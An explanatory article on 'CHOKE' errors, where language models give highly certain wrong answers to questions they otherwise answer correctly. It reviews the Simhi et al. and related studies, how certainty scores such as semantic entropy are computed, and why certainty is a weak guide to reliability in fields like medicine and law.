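# Confident hallucinations in language models, and why certainty is a poor guide to reliability in medicine and law

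## What it means for a model to know, to be certain and to be wrong

A language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question piece by piece, assigning a probability to every piece it might write next. Researchers call its false answers hallucinations. Much of the work on detecting them assumes that the probabilities reveal them, because a model that lacks a fact should spread its probability over several possible answers. CHOKE errors (Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence) do not fit that assumption. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) introduced the name in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* for wrong answers that a model gives with high certainty to questions it otherwise answers correctly. They consider such errors most worrying in fields like medicine and law, where people often take a model's certainty as a sign that its answer is reliable, though their experiments used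 general-knowledge questions.

One of their examples involves Mistral-Instruct, the conversational version of a small model from the French company Mistral. After giving it a few sample questions and answers, the researchers asked "who published harry potter and the prisoner of azkaban?" The model replied "Scholastic Inc", the book's American publisher and the answer the dataset lists as correct. The researchers then placed a short message before the same question, written in the voice of a schoolchild who wants help with the tricky parts of a big project. The message had nothing to do with publishers, but the model now replied "J.K. Rowling", the book's author. The first piece of that answer had a probability of 0.99. When the researchers drew more answers to the same prompt, all of them meant the same thing, so the semantic entropy (a measure of how widely the meanings of repeated answers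 spread) was practically zero.

The idea took shape over about a year. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors caused by missing knowledge (HK−) from errors made despite having the knowledge (HK+), but did not look at certainty. The CHOKE paper added certainty in a first version in February 2025, which the researchers revised in August and published in November in the Findings of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. In October, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had already combined the two distinctions in *HACK* and renamed the CHOKE error Certainty Misalignment (CM). Agreement among the three papers is not independent confirmation, because Adi Simhi and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel co-wrote all three, and everyone who worked on the first two also co-wrote *HACK*.

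### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next, and these probabilities add up to one. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete.

Suppose the question is which ocean the Java Trench belongs to, and the model gives "Indian" a probability of 0.7, "Pacific" 0.2 and "Atlantic" 0.1 (invented figures). Under greedy decoding the software always takes the most probable token, so it writes "Indian" every time. Under sampling it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and about three runs in ten begin with the wrong ocean. A setting called temperature, written T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The software raises each probability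 to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the example's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the most likely option is chosen more often. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Temperatures above 1 make unlikely options more probable.

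The finished text does not show most of this. A model that gives "Indian" a probability of 0.99 and a model that gives it 0.4, with "Pacific" at 0.35, both write "Indian" under greedy decoding. A reader cannot tell the two models apart from that output, but can by looking at the probabilities or by asking the question ten times with sampling switched on.

### Knowing

The model computes these probabilities using its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It knows that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean only in the sense that the question makes the right answer probable, since the parameters contain no written entry for the fact. Such knowledge comes in degrees, so Simhi and colleagues describe it as a spectrum, from little or no association between a question and its correct answer to a strong one. They study the two ends and leave out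 the middle, where the cause of an error is harder to establish.

The researchers test what a model can answer from its parameters alone by using closed-book question answering, in which the model gets no documents or search engine. The questions come from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and have answers of at most a few words. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly in all six attempts in a plain format, and as unknown if it answers correctly in none of them.

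"Know" is thus shorthand for a pattern of behaviour, and it can mislead in both directions. A model that fails all six attempts may still hold the fact in some form. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge this in the HACK paper, citing evidence that models can encode a fact and yet consistently fail to produce it. A model that passes has shown only that it can produce the answer in one format, and errors despite knowledge occur because that ability does not carry over to every other format.

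Knowledge can also be defined more narrowly. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* tests whether the correct answer already has substantial probability when the model commits to a wrong one. This was true of 16% to 47% of hallucinations in instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. The test compares the right and wrong answers within a single prompt, whereas the CHOKE experiments compare two prompts. The difference matters in the Harry Potter example, where the model can name the publisher when asked plainly. If "J.K. Rowling" has 0.99 of the probability at the first token under the schoolchild's prompt, at most 0.01 remains for Scholastic and everything else.

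### Being wrong

The word hallucination is sometimes used more broadly, for example to include contradicting a document the user has supplied. In CHOKE research, it means any answer that does not match the dataset's reference answer. This definition allows automatic grading, but it also includes some doubtful cases. In another published CHOKE example, the question is "who played the mom on lost in space?" The model answers "June Lockhart", the reference answer, when given the plain prompt, and "Molly Parker" when given the reworded one. Lockhart played the mother in the 1960s television series, and Parker played her in the 2018 remake. The second answer counts as a hallucination even though it is a reasonable answer to the question.

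It is hard to tell from a handful of examples how common such cases are. In the HACK paper, Simhi and colleagues read forty randomly chosen answers that their matching rule had marked as hallucinations and judged one to be essentially correct. This suggests that most of the labels are right, but forty is a small sample, and someone who checks only whether an answer resembles the reference could easily miss a question with two defensible answers.

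### Being certain

Certainty in these experiments is a score that researchers compute from the model's output probabilities or from repeated samples. They compute it for the wrong answer, which the model gives to the reworded prompt, not for the earlier right one. An answer counts as certain if its score is above a cut-off called the certainty threshold.

A probability near one can be weak evidence that a model is certain of its answer. In another CHOKE example, Llama-Instruct, asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, moves from "hydrogen chloride" to "hydrogen gas" with a probability of 0.98. That probability is measured at the start of the answer, and both answers start with "hydrogen", so on its own it does little to show which one the model is more likely to give. The semantic entropy, again practically zero, is better evidence because it is calculated by comparing whole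 answers.

A model's certainty is useful to the extent that it matches the model's accuracy, and this match is called calibration. When a well-calibrated model scores answers at 80%, about 80% of them are right. Calibration is a property of large groups of answers, so a single confident error doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get about one in a hundred of its 99% answers wrong. The important questions are how many confident errors a model makes and whether anything distinguishes them from correct answers with the same score.

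Training affects calibration. Developers first train a base model to continue documents, using a vast body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations, which produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use in chat. Simhi and colleagues report in the HACK paper that certainty separated right answers from wrong ones less well in the instruction-tuned models than in the base models, in line with earlier findings about such training.

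### Four combinations of knowledge and certainty

The HACK scheme sorts every wrong answer by two questions: whether the model passed the knowledge test, and whether its certainty exceeded the threshold.

| Name in the HACK paper | Knowledge test | Certainty | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty Misalignment (CHOKE error) | passed (HK+) | high | "J.K. Rowling" at 0.99, from a model that names Scholastic when asked plainly |
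| Hesitation | passed (HK+) | low | "Pacific" at 0.4 with "Indian" just behind, from a model that names the Indian Ocean when asked plainly |
| Uninformed Guess | failed (HK−) | high | "Sydney" at 0.95 as the capital of Australia, from a model that never answers "Canberra" |
| Informed Hedging | failed (HK−) | low | a different name on each attempt for the winner of an obscure prize |

The first illustration and its score come from a published case. In the second, the change of answer is real but the probabilities are invented. Mistral-7B moved the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific after it was told to keep its replies "entirely grounded in facts". The last two cases are invented.

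"Informed Hedging" refers to hedging in the model's probabilities, and the sentence it writes may express no doubt. "Uninformed Guess" covers both falsehoods that the model has memorised and plausible inventions that happen to score highly.

"Sydney" and "Rowling" are both wrong answers with high certainty scores, so they look alike from outside. The model that answers "Sydney" has learned something false, perhaps because many people who write about Australia make the same mistake. Its certainty reflects what it learned, and it will answer "Sydney" again if asked more plainly. The model that answers "Rowling" can give the right answer, but after a few irrelevant sentences it is just as certain of a wrong one. Earlier studies had shown that models hallucinate with high certainty, but those errors could have come from bad or missing training data. The knowledge test is designed to rule out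 that explanation, and it does so to the extent that six correct answers out of six show that a model knows the answer.

The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. A model that lacks a fact needs an outside source, or should decline to answer. If the model has the fact, a different prompt or an intervention in its computation might bring it out. Simhi and colleagues tested a change of prompt in 2024 by adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of errors despite knowledge, depending on the model, the dataset and the kind of prompt that had caused the error. It corrected at most 3.2% of errors from missing knowledge. The result supports separating errors by whether the model has the fact, but they did not sort the errors by certainty, so it remains open whether the instruction corrects the most certain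 errors as often.

### The assumption that wrong answers come with low certainty

CHOKE errors test the assumption that wrong answers come with low certainty. The assumption is plausible, since a model that has seen a fact many times should put most of its probability on one answer, while a model that has not should spread it over several. Certainty scores are also convenient in real use, where the correct answer isn't known, because computing them requires no reference answer, expert or search. They also make possible a simple safeguard called abstention, in which the system withholds answers that score below a chosen threshold and perhaps passes those questions to a person. Several studies have found that abstention reduces hallucinations while withholding few correct answers.

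In the HACK experiments, correct answers tended to have higher certainty scores than wrong ones. But among errors on questions the model had shown it could answer correctly, Simhi and colleagues classed between 9% and 43% as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. A rule that withholds uncertain answers would not catch these errors, and ordinary evaluation does not identify them either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the prevailing tests for checking only accuracy, so that a wrong answer given with high confidence counts the same as one given with suitable doubt.

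Everyday talk of a "confident" model conflates three things that can differ. The first is the computed certainty described above. The second is stated confidence, as when a model writes "I am 95% sure". The model generates that sentence token by token like any other text, and the figure in it need not match the underlying probabilities. The HACK paper cites earlier work that found such self-reports often unreliable. The third is tone. A model with good grammar and no "maybe" sounds assured whether the first token of its answer had a probability of 0.99 or 0.4.

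People who use a chat program mostly see the confidence the model states and how assured its prose sounds. Computed certainty is available to developers who run the model themselves or whose supplier passes on the probabilities, and they can use it in a product to filter answers or warn users. The CHOKE experiments measured only computed certainty, so their results apply directly to a hospital or law firm whose software filters answers by such a score. Doctors and lawyers who rely on the model's stated percentage or its assured tone need evidence from studies that measured those signals.

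## How a small change of wording makes a model miss an answer it knows

To identify a CHOKE error, researchers first work out which questions a model can answer, then find harmless prompts that make it miss some of them, and only then consider how certain it is. Simhi and colleagues designed the first two steps in 2024 and reused them, with more prompts, in the HACK paper. Their main results on knowledge come from three base models with seven to nine billion parameters: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

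### The knowledge test

Simhi and colleagues started with 30,000 random questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They kept only questions with answers of at most five tokens, and excluded Natural Questions items with no answer or more than one. This left about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 22,900 from Natural Questions.

Each question follows three example questions with correct answers, such as the capital of France (Paris) or the square root of 64 (8), which show the model the format and expected length. The model then answers six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and each answer stops after five tokens. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer word for word, so a right answer in different words is marked wrong.

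The HACK paper gives these results:

| Model | Dataset | Right all six times | Mixed | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

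Few questions get a mix of right and wrong answers, probably in part because the temperature is low. In the invented Java Trench example, where "Indian" had a probability of 0.7, the greedy answer is always right and each sample at a temperature of 0.5 is right about 91% of the time, so the model would get all six answers right in roughly 60% of tests. If "Indian" had a probability of 0.2 and "Pacific" 0.7, the model would get all six wrong in about two-thirds of tests. The test therefore labels many partly known facts as simply "known" or "unknown", and a model can get all six answers right while still giving other answers a real probability.

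Simhi and colleagues could not easily check the labels against the truth, so they checked whether the labels were stable. They repeated the test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions in eight versions, which differed in temperature, in the number and length of the answers, or in the sample questions. On average, two versions gave the same label to 92% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. The version with no sample questions agreed with the others only about 80% of the time. Without it, the average agreement is roughly 96% to 98%. Later steering experiments also supported the labels, since steering corrected more errors on known questions than on unknown ones.

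### The reworded prompts

In the second step, the model gets the known questions again, with new text in front and one sample question instead of three. It answers each question once, under greedy decoding. A wrong answer counts as an error despite knowledge (HK+). Because greedy decoding involves no random sampling, something in the new prompt must explain the error.

In their mildest prompts, Simhi and colleagues ask for "entirely factual and precise" answers, using ten versions of the instruction written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT also rewrote a request for help with "very hard questions" in the voices of ten personas, including a nervous grandmother and an Australian who calls the questions "tough nuts to crack". Another prompt is a story about two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard general-knowledge test. Alice is smarter, but Bob has to answer, and half marks are enough to pass. The story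 contains deliberate misspellings such as "acheive" and "guss".

For the HACK paper, Simhi and colleagues added a "realistic" set of 56 prompts. Four are requests for help, including the schoolchild's message from the Harry Potter example. Another asks for clear answers based on verifiable facts. The researchers wrote it with GPT-4o's help, following common advice on writing prompts, and fifty more are paraphrases of it. The last is the Alice and Bob story, misspellings included, which fits poorly in a set meant to resemble ordinary use. The researchers found requests much like the other prompts in records of real chatbot conversations, such as "Can you help me with some math?"

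They also checked whether people find the realistic prompts neutral. Four graduate students rated prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading), ignoring the questions that followed. Each student saw twelve questions in three versions: one with a realistic prompt, one that gave the model a harmless role such as a CNN reporter, and one with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions. The realistic prompts scored 2.56 on average, the roles 2.33 and the jailbreaks 3.60.

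The students clearly found the realistic prompts less leading than the jailbreaks, but a prompt can be less leading than a jailbreak and still not be neutral. The realistic prompts scored 2.56, between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral" on the students' scale. The study covered five of the prompts, and only two differed significantly from the jailbreaks when the researchers compared them one at a time, possibly because each had so few ratings. Human ratings also cannot show whether a phrase like "a bit tricky" influences a model.

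### The Java Trench, step by step

Mistral-7B first gets three sample questions, then "The Java Trench is part of which ocean?" It correctly answers "Indian Ocean" all six times.

In the second step, the prompt begins "Generate replies that are entirely grounded in facts and precision", followed by a sample question about the number of continents and its answer, 7. The trench question comes next, worded exactly as before, and the model answers "Pacific Ocean". The mistake is plausible because most of the world's deepest trenches are in the Pacific, but nothing in the added text mentions trenches or oceans.

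The other models made similar mistakes when given the same kind of instruction. Asked for the technical term for a solid with five flat faces, Gemma changed its answer from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. In all three cases, the wrong answer is closely related to the right one.

### How often models miss known questions

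The table shows errors as a percentage of the questions each model had answered correctly six times out of six. The last column comes from a harsher experiment in the 2024 paper, in which Simhi and colleagues gave the model three sample questions with false answers, such as Berlin for the capital of France.

| Model | Dataset | Realistic | Accuracy instruction | Persona | Alice and Bob | False samples |
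|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | TriviaQA | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.9 |
| Llama | TriviaQA | 5.2 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Mistral | TriviaQA | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 18.3 |
| Gemma | Natural Questions | 7.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 23.5 |
| Llama | Natural Questions | 10.6 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 15.7 |
| Mistral | Natural Questions | 9.2 | 9.7 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 21.8 |

Without false samples, the models missed about 4% to 6% of the questions they knew in TriviaQA and 7% to 14% in Natural Questions. Only the "realistic" figures were new in the HACK paper. The figures for the accuracy instruction, the personas and the Alice and Bob story are identical in both papers, so they are a single measurement rather than a replication.

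Errors from missing knowledge are much more common. With the Alice and Bob prompt, Llama missed 978 TriviaQA questions that it had passed in the knowledge test and 7,356 that it had never answered correctly.

False samples cause far more errors than any of the milder prompts, and some of the errors are strange. Given three false samples, Llama named John F. Kennedy instead of Helmut Kohl as the first chancellor of united Germany, and Mistral said that the stars on the American flag are red.

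### Different models miss different questions

The three models know the answers to many of the same questions. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the questions two models know with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either. It was about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions.

The models' errors on questions they both know overlap much less, with a similarity of only 0.09 to 0.16. The paper describes the denominator as all the questions both models know, but with error rates of 4% to 6% the TriviaQA values could not then reach 0.09, so the denominator must be the questions that at least one of the two models missed. If two models make equally many errors, these similarities mean that about one in six to one in four of one model's errors also occur in the other.

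That similarity is low, but higher than chance would produce. Two models that each missed a random 5% of the questions would have a similarity of about 0.03. Some questions evidently cause errors in more than one model, perhaps because the fact is obscure or the question has two defensible answers. But such questions can't account for most of the errors, or the overlap would be higher. Because the overlap is low, a list of questions one model gets wrong is of little use for testing another, so Simhi and colleagues build a separate dataset for each model.

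Errors overlap more when the same model gets two different kinds of prompt. The similarity between the two sets of errors is 0.29 to 0.47, so roughly half of the errors made with one kind of prompt recur with the other.

### How much of the effect comes from the wording

A weakness of the design is that the reworded prompts differ from the knowledge test in two ways: they add new text, and they include one sample question instead of three. Mistral's change of answer from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific could be due to the added instruction, the missing samples or both.

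To separate the effect of the added text from errors the model would make anyway, the researchers could give it one sample question with no added text and count how many known questions it misses. If Llama missed 3% of its known TriviaQA questions with that plain prompt, for instance, the accuracy instruction would account for only about 2 of the 5 percentage points. Neither the 2024 results nor those in the HACK paper include this baseline alongside the error rates.

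The closest evidence comes from the stability check on the knowledge test, where removing all three sample questions, with no other change, changed the label of about one question in five. Some of those questions probably only moved into or out of the mixed group, and without samples a model may answer in a full sentence and hit the five-token limit before it reaches the answer. Going from three samples to one is a smaller change, but the number of samples clearly matters, and an effect of a few percentage points would explain a good part of the TriviaQA rates.

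Other results suggest that wording does have some effect of its own. All the milder prompts include one sample question, so differences between them cannot come from the number of samples. On Natural Questions, Mistral missed 9.2% of known questions with the realistic prompts and 12.5% with the personas. But for Gemma on TriviaQA, the rates for all four kinds of prompt were within half a percentage point of each other, even though one contains a demand for accuracy and another a suggestion that half marks will do. If the content of the prompt were the main cause, those rates would probably differ more. The experiment with false samples uses three samples in both steps, so the number of samples cannot explain its result, but it tests the effect of misinformation rather than harmless rewording.

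This uncertainty matters less for whether CHOKE errors exist than for what causes them. A prompt with one correct sample question is as harmless as a prompt with three, and a model that answers correctly with one but not the other is unreliable, whichever change is responsible. But these figures do not show that a polite request or an instruction to be accurate makes models get 4% to 14% of known answers wrong.

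### Grading mistakes and induced errors

Some of the counted errors may be correct answers in a different form. Simhi and colleagues checked forty by hand and found one such case, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 13%. Even at 13%, excluding these cases would lower a 5% error rate only to a little over 4%.

Word-for-word matching causes more trouble with instruction-tuned models, which sometimes gave a synonym of the reference answer or no answer at all. Before measuring certainty, Simhi and colleagues therefore used a set of rules to remove doubtful cases, such as answers that contained a synonym of the reference answer or differed from it by only a couple of letters. The rules removed between 10% and 45% of the supposed hallucinations. The researchers call the rules very harsh, so some real errors were probably removed too, but the size of the cut shows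 how much word-for-word matching can overcount hallucinations. The error rates in the table above come from base models and an earlier stage of the work, without these rules.

It is also hard to say how often ordinary users would run into such errors. The researchers chose prompts because they produced errors, which they describe as a main limitation of the work. Errors in normal use may have different triggers and properties. Error rates could be lower in normal use, or they could be higher because real conversations are often much longer than these prompts and contain more that could mislead a model. Results on trivia questions also don't directly show what happens when someone rewords a clinical or legal question.

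### Facts that a model holds but never states

The "unknown" label has a different weakness, because a model can fail all six attempts and still encode the fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inside-Out* by measuring how well a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, whether or not it would produce the right answer itself.

They define knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method $S$, which gives each candidate answer a number. For a question $q$, they form every possible pair of one correct answer $a$ and one incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$, and call the set of pairs $\Omega$. Knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

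$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 when its pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a method that orders five correctly scores 0.83.

The researchers compared external and internal methods of scoring answers. External methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer itself, or of the word "True" when the researchers ask the model whether the answer is correct. The internal method is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to predict whether an answer is correct. If the probe ranks answers better than every external method, the researchers conclude that the model has knowledge its outputs do not reveal.

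They tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1, and a second language model graded them. The probe outperformed the external methods in all three models. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

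For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. The knowledge test would almost certainly classify such a question as unknown.

How much this matters depends on what counts as knowing. Recognising the right name in a list is easier than coming up with it, for people as well as for classifiers, and a fact that never appears in 1,000 answers is of little use to someone who asks the question. But if such facts count as knowledge, some of the errors that Simhi and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge are failures to retrieve it, and their count of errors despite knowledge would be too low. The "known" label doesn't have this problem, because it rests on answers the model actually gave, and CHOKE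 errors depend only on that label. Five of the eight researchers who wrote *Inside-Out* also worked on the HACK paper.

### Starting from the wrong answers

Simhi and colleagues start with questions that a model reliably answers correctly and look for prompts that make it answer wrongly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) instead start with questions that a model has answered wrongly and look for an equivalent prompt that produces the right answer.

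Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two collections of short factual questions. They combined up to 30 paraphrases of each question with three instructions on how to answer and five decoding settings. If any combination led to the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation.

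With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. When an added instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, but the share of semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%.

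A paraphrase can give away part of an answer, so Kim and colleagues checked for hints. They compared the probability of the correct answer $A$ after the paraphrase $V$ with its probability after the original question $Q$:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

A helpful hint would make this difference positive. The difference was centred near zero both for questions that some paraphrase got the model to answer correctly and for questions where no paraphrase worked, so hints do not seem to explain the result.

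A single correct answer to a paraphrase is enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion, so the 62% figure does not mean that models know the answers to 62% of the questions they get wrong, at least in the sense of the knowledge test. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the thirty paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four paraphrases respectively. With so many attempts, some correct answers may be lucky guesses. The researchers point out that the label also depends on how many paraphrases are tested, since another paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse. They found that the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

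Kim and colleagues found many facts that a model states after some wordings and not after others. The knowledge test would miss most of this variation because it uses a single wording and a low temperature, so its low share of mixed questions (3% to 5%) doesn't show that models either know a fact or don't. Models would probably get some of the 30% of TriviaQA questions that the test labels as unknown right if the questions were worded differently. The results also help with the missing control, because answers changed when questions were paraphrased, even though no sample questions were removed.

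The two kinds of error also responded differently to attempts at correction. Kim and colleagues ran seven existing methods that use signs of uncertainty to find hallucinations. On average, 29.5% of the semantic illusions these methods flagged ended up with a correct answer, compared with 3.9% of the confabulations. The 2024 experiment that added an instruction to be factual showed the same pattern when it compared errors made despite knowledge with errors from missing knowledge. Yet researchers don't routinely check whether rewording helps. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that about 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge. Most of those papers had not tested whether a different phrasing, instruction or decoding setting would have been enough.

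Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident if it expresses no doubt in words. They did not sort the semantic illusions by the probability the model gave its answers, so their 62% includes both answers the model nearly got right and answers to which it gave almost all of its probability.

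## How certainty is measured and how often wrong answers pass as certain

Kim and colleagues looked for words of doubt. Simhi and colleagues instead calculate a certainty score for each wrong answer and compare it with a threshold, so their count of CHOKE errors depends on how they calculate the score and where they set the threshold. Two of their three scores are based only on the start of the answer, and the third compares whole answers from repeated runs of the same prompt.

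### Two scores from the first token

The simplest certainty score is the probability of the first token of the answer. Chat models often begin with a phrase like "The answer is", so the researchers skip a list of such words and symbols and use the first token after them. They ignore the rest of the answer because later tokens often have a high probability whether or not the answer is right. Once a model has written "J.K.", "Rowling" almost always follows, even if the question was about a publisher.

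The second score is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens. Suppose a model gives "Indian" a probability of 0.55. If "Pacific" has 0.40, the gap is 0.15 and the model is close to answering "Pacific" instead. If no other token has more than 0.02, the gap is at least 0.53 and no other answer is close. The first score is 0.55 in both cases.

When a token's probability is high, it is nearly the same as the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's. If a token has a probability of 0.95, the next most likely token can have at most 0.05, so the gap is at least 0.90. When an error counts as certain on both scores, the second score therefore adds little evidence to the first.

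Both scores also depend on how the model phrases its answer. As the hydrochloric acid example showed, two different answers can begin with the same token, which makes the model look more certain than it is. It can also look less certain than it is when it divides its probability among several ways of beginning the same answer.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed an uncertainty score based on the meanings of a model's answers instead of their wording. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The model seems undecided if each wording counts as a separate answer, but the first two mean the same thing, so 0.9 of its probability is on Paris.

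To calculate the score, they first sample several answers to the same prompt. They then group answers that mean the same thing, which they define as each answer implying the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model called DeBERTa, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, does the grouping. When the researchers checked 300 answers by hand, its judgements were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA. Finally, they add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the result:

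$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is one of the meanings, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives an answer with that meaning. The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. With natural logarithms, two equally likely meanings give an entropy of 0.69 nats and ten give 2.30. Low entropy means high certainty, so this scale runs in the opposite direction from the other two.

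In the CHOKE experiments, Simhi and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and one more at 0.1, each at most ten tokens long. If a model departs from its usual answer 10% of the time, ten samples still have a 35% chance of all agreeing. An entropy of zero therefore shows that one answer dominates, but it can't distinguish a model that gives that answer 90% of the time from one that gives it 99.9% of the time.

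Semantic entropy is one of the better general-purpose signs of error. Researchers often judge measures of certainty by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reported an average of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over wordings rather than meanings. Even with semantic entropy, a wrong answer scores as more certain than a right one in about a fifth of such pairs.

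Farquhar and his co-authors designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains this limit theoretically by dividing total uncertainty into two parts. Semantic entropy measures only the first, which is the spread in one given model's answers. The second, epistemic uncertainty, comes from missing information and may not show up in a single model's samples.

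### The printed formula and the computed scores

Both papers on certain errors print a different formula for semantic entropy:

$$SE \approx -\frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \log p(c_i \mid x)$$

$C$ is the number of meanings. This version takes a plain average over the meanings, while the definition above weights each meaning by its probability. The difference is large. Suppose a model answers the Java Trench question ten times and writes "Pacific" nine times and "Indian" once, with each answer counting equally. The weighted formula gives

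$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

and the printed one, read literally, gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) \approx 1.20$$

Both formulas give 0.69 for a five-five split. The printed formula would therefore wrongly rate a model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten as less certain than one that is evenly divided.

Kuhn and colleagues present the formula in the original paper as a way to estimate entropy from a limited number of samples. It works if the average is over the ten answers rather than the two meanings, because each meaning then counts once for every answer that expresses it. Nine terms of 0.105 and one of 2.303 average 0.33, which is the correct entropy. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* criticises the original paper for introducing semantic entropy "without proper theoretical grounding" and derives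 its own estimators.

The scores in the first CHOKE paper suggest that Simhi and colleagues used the weighted formula. The paper lists an entropy of 0.14 for one of Mistral's errors and 0.23 for one of Gemma-Instruct's. If the probabilities of the meanings add up to one, the printed formula can't produce either number, because it gives 0 for a single meaning and at least 0.69 for two or more. The weighted formula gives about 0.14 when one meaning has 97% of the probability, and about 0.23 when one has 94%. The researchers also say they followed the code released for the original method. The printed formula is therefore probably an error in the write-up that doesn't affect the results, but anyone who implements it as printed will get misleading scores.

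### Setting the threshold

Each score is a number on a scale, so the researchers need a threshold to separate certain answers from uncertain ones. They choose it separately for each model, using answers to questions that the model passed in the knowledge test. If $W(t)$ is the number of wrong answers that score above a cut-off $t$, and $R(t)$ is the number of right answers that score below it, the threshold is

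$$T^* = \arg\min_t \, [\,W(t) + R(t)\,]$$

$T^*$ is the value of $t$ that minimizes this total. It is the threshold that would work best if certainty were a reliable guide to correctness. The CHOKE errors are the wrong answers whose certainty is still above this threshold.

The better threshold depends on how many right and wrong answers go into the calculation. With the schoolchild's prompt, Mistral gave 18,916 right answers and 691 wrong ones to TriviaQA questions it knew, or about 27 to 1. Suppose, using invented percentages, that raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would reclassify 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones as uncertain. If all the answers count, the change removes 138 certain errors but makes 946 right answers uncertain, so the lower threshold scores better under the formula. With 691 answers of each kind, it still removes 138 certain errors but makes only 35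 right answers uncertain, so the higher threshold scores better.

Simhi and colleagues use equal numbers to avoid exaggerating the phenomenon. In their first trials, the natural ratio produced lower thresholds and a larger share of high-certainty errors.

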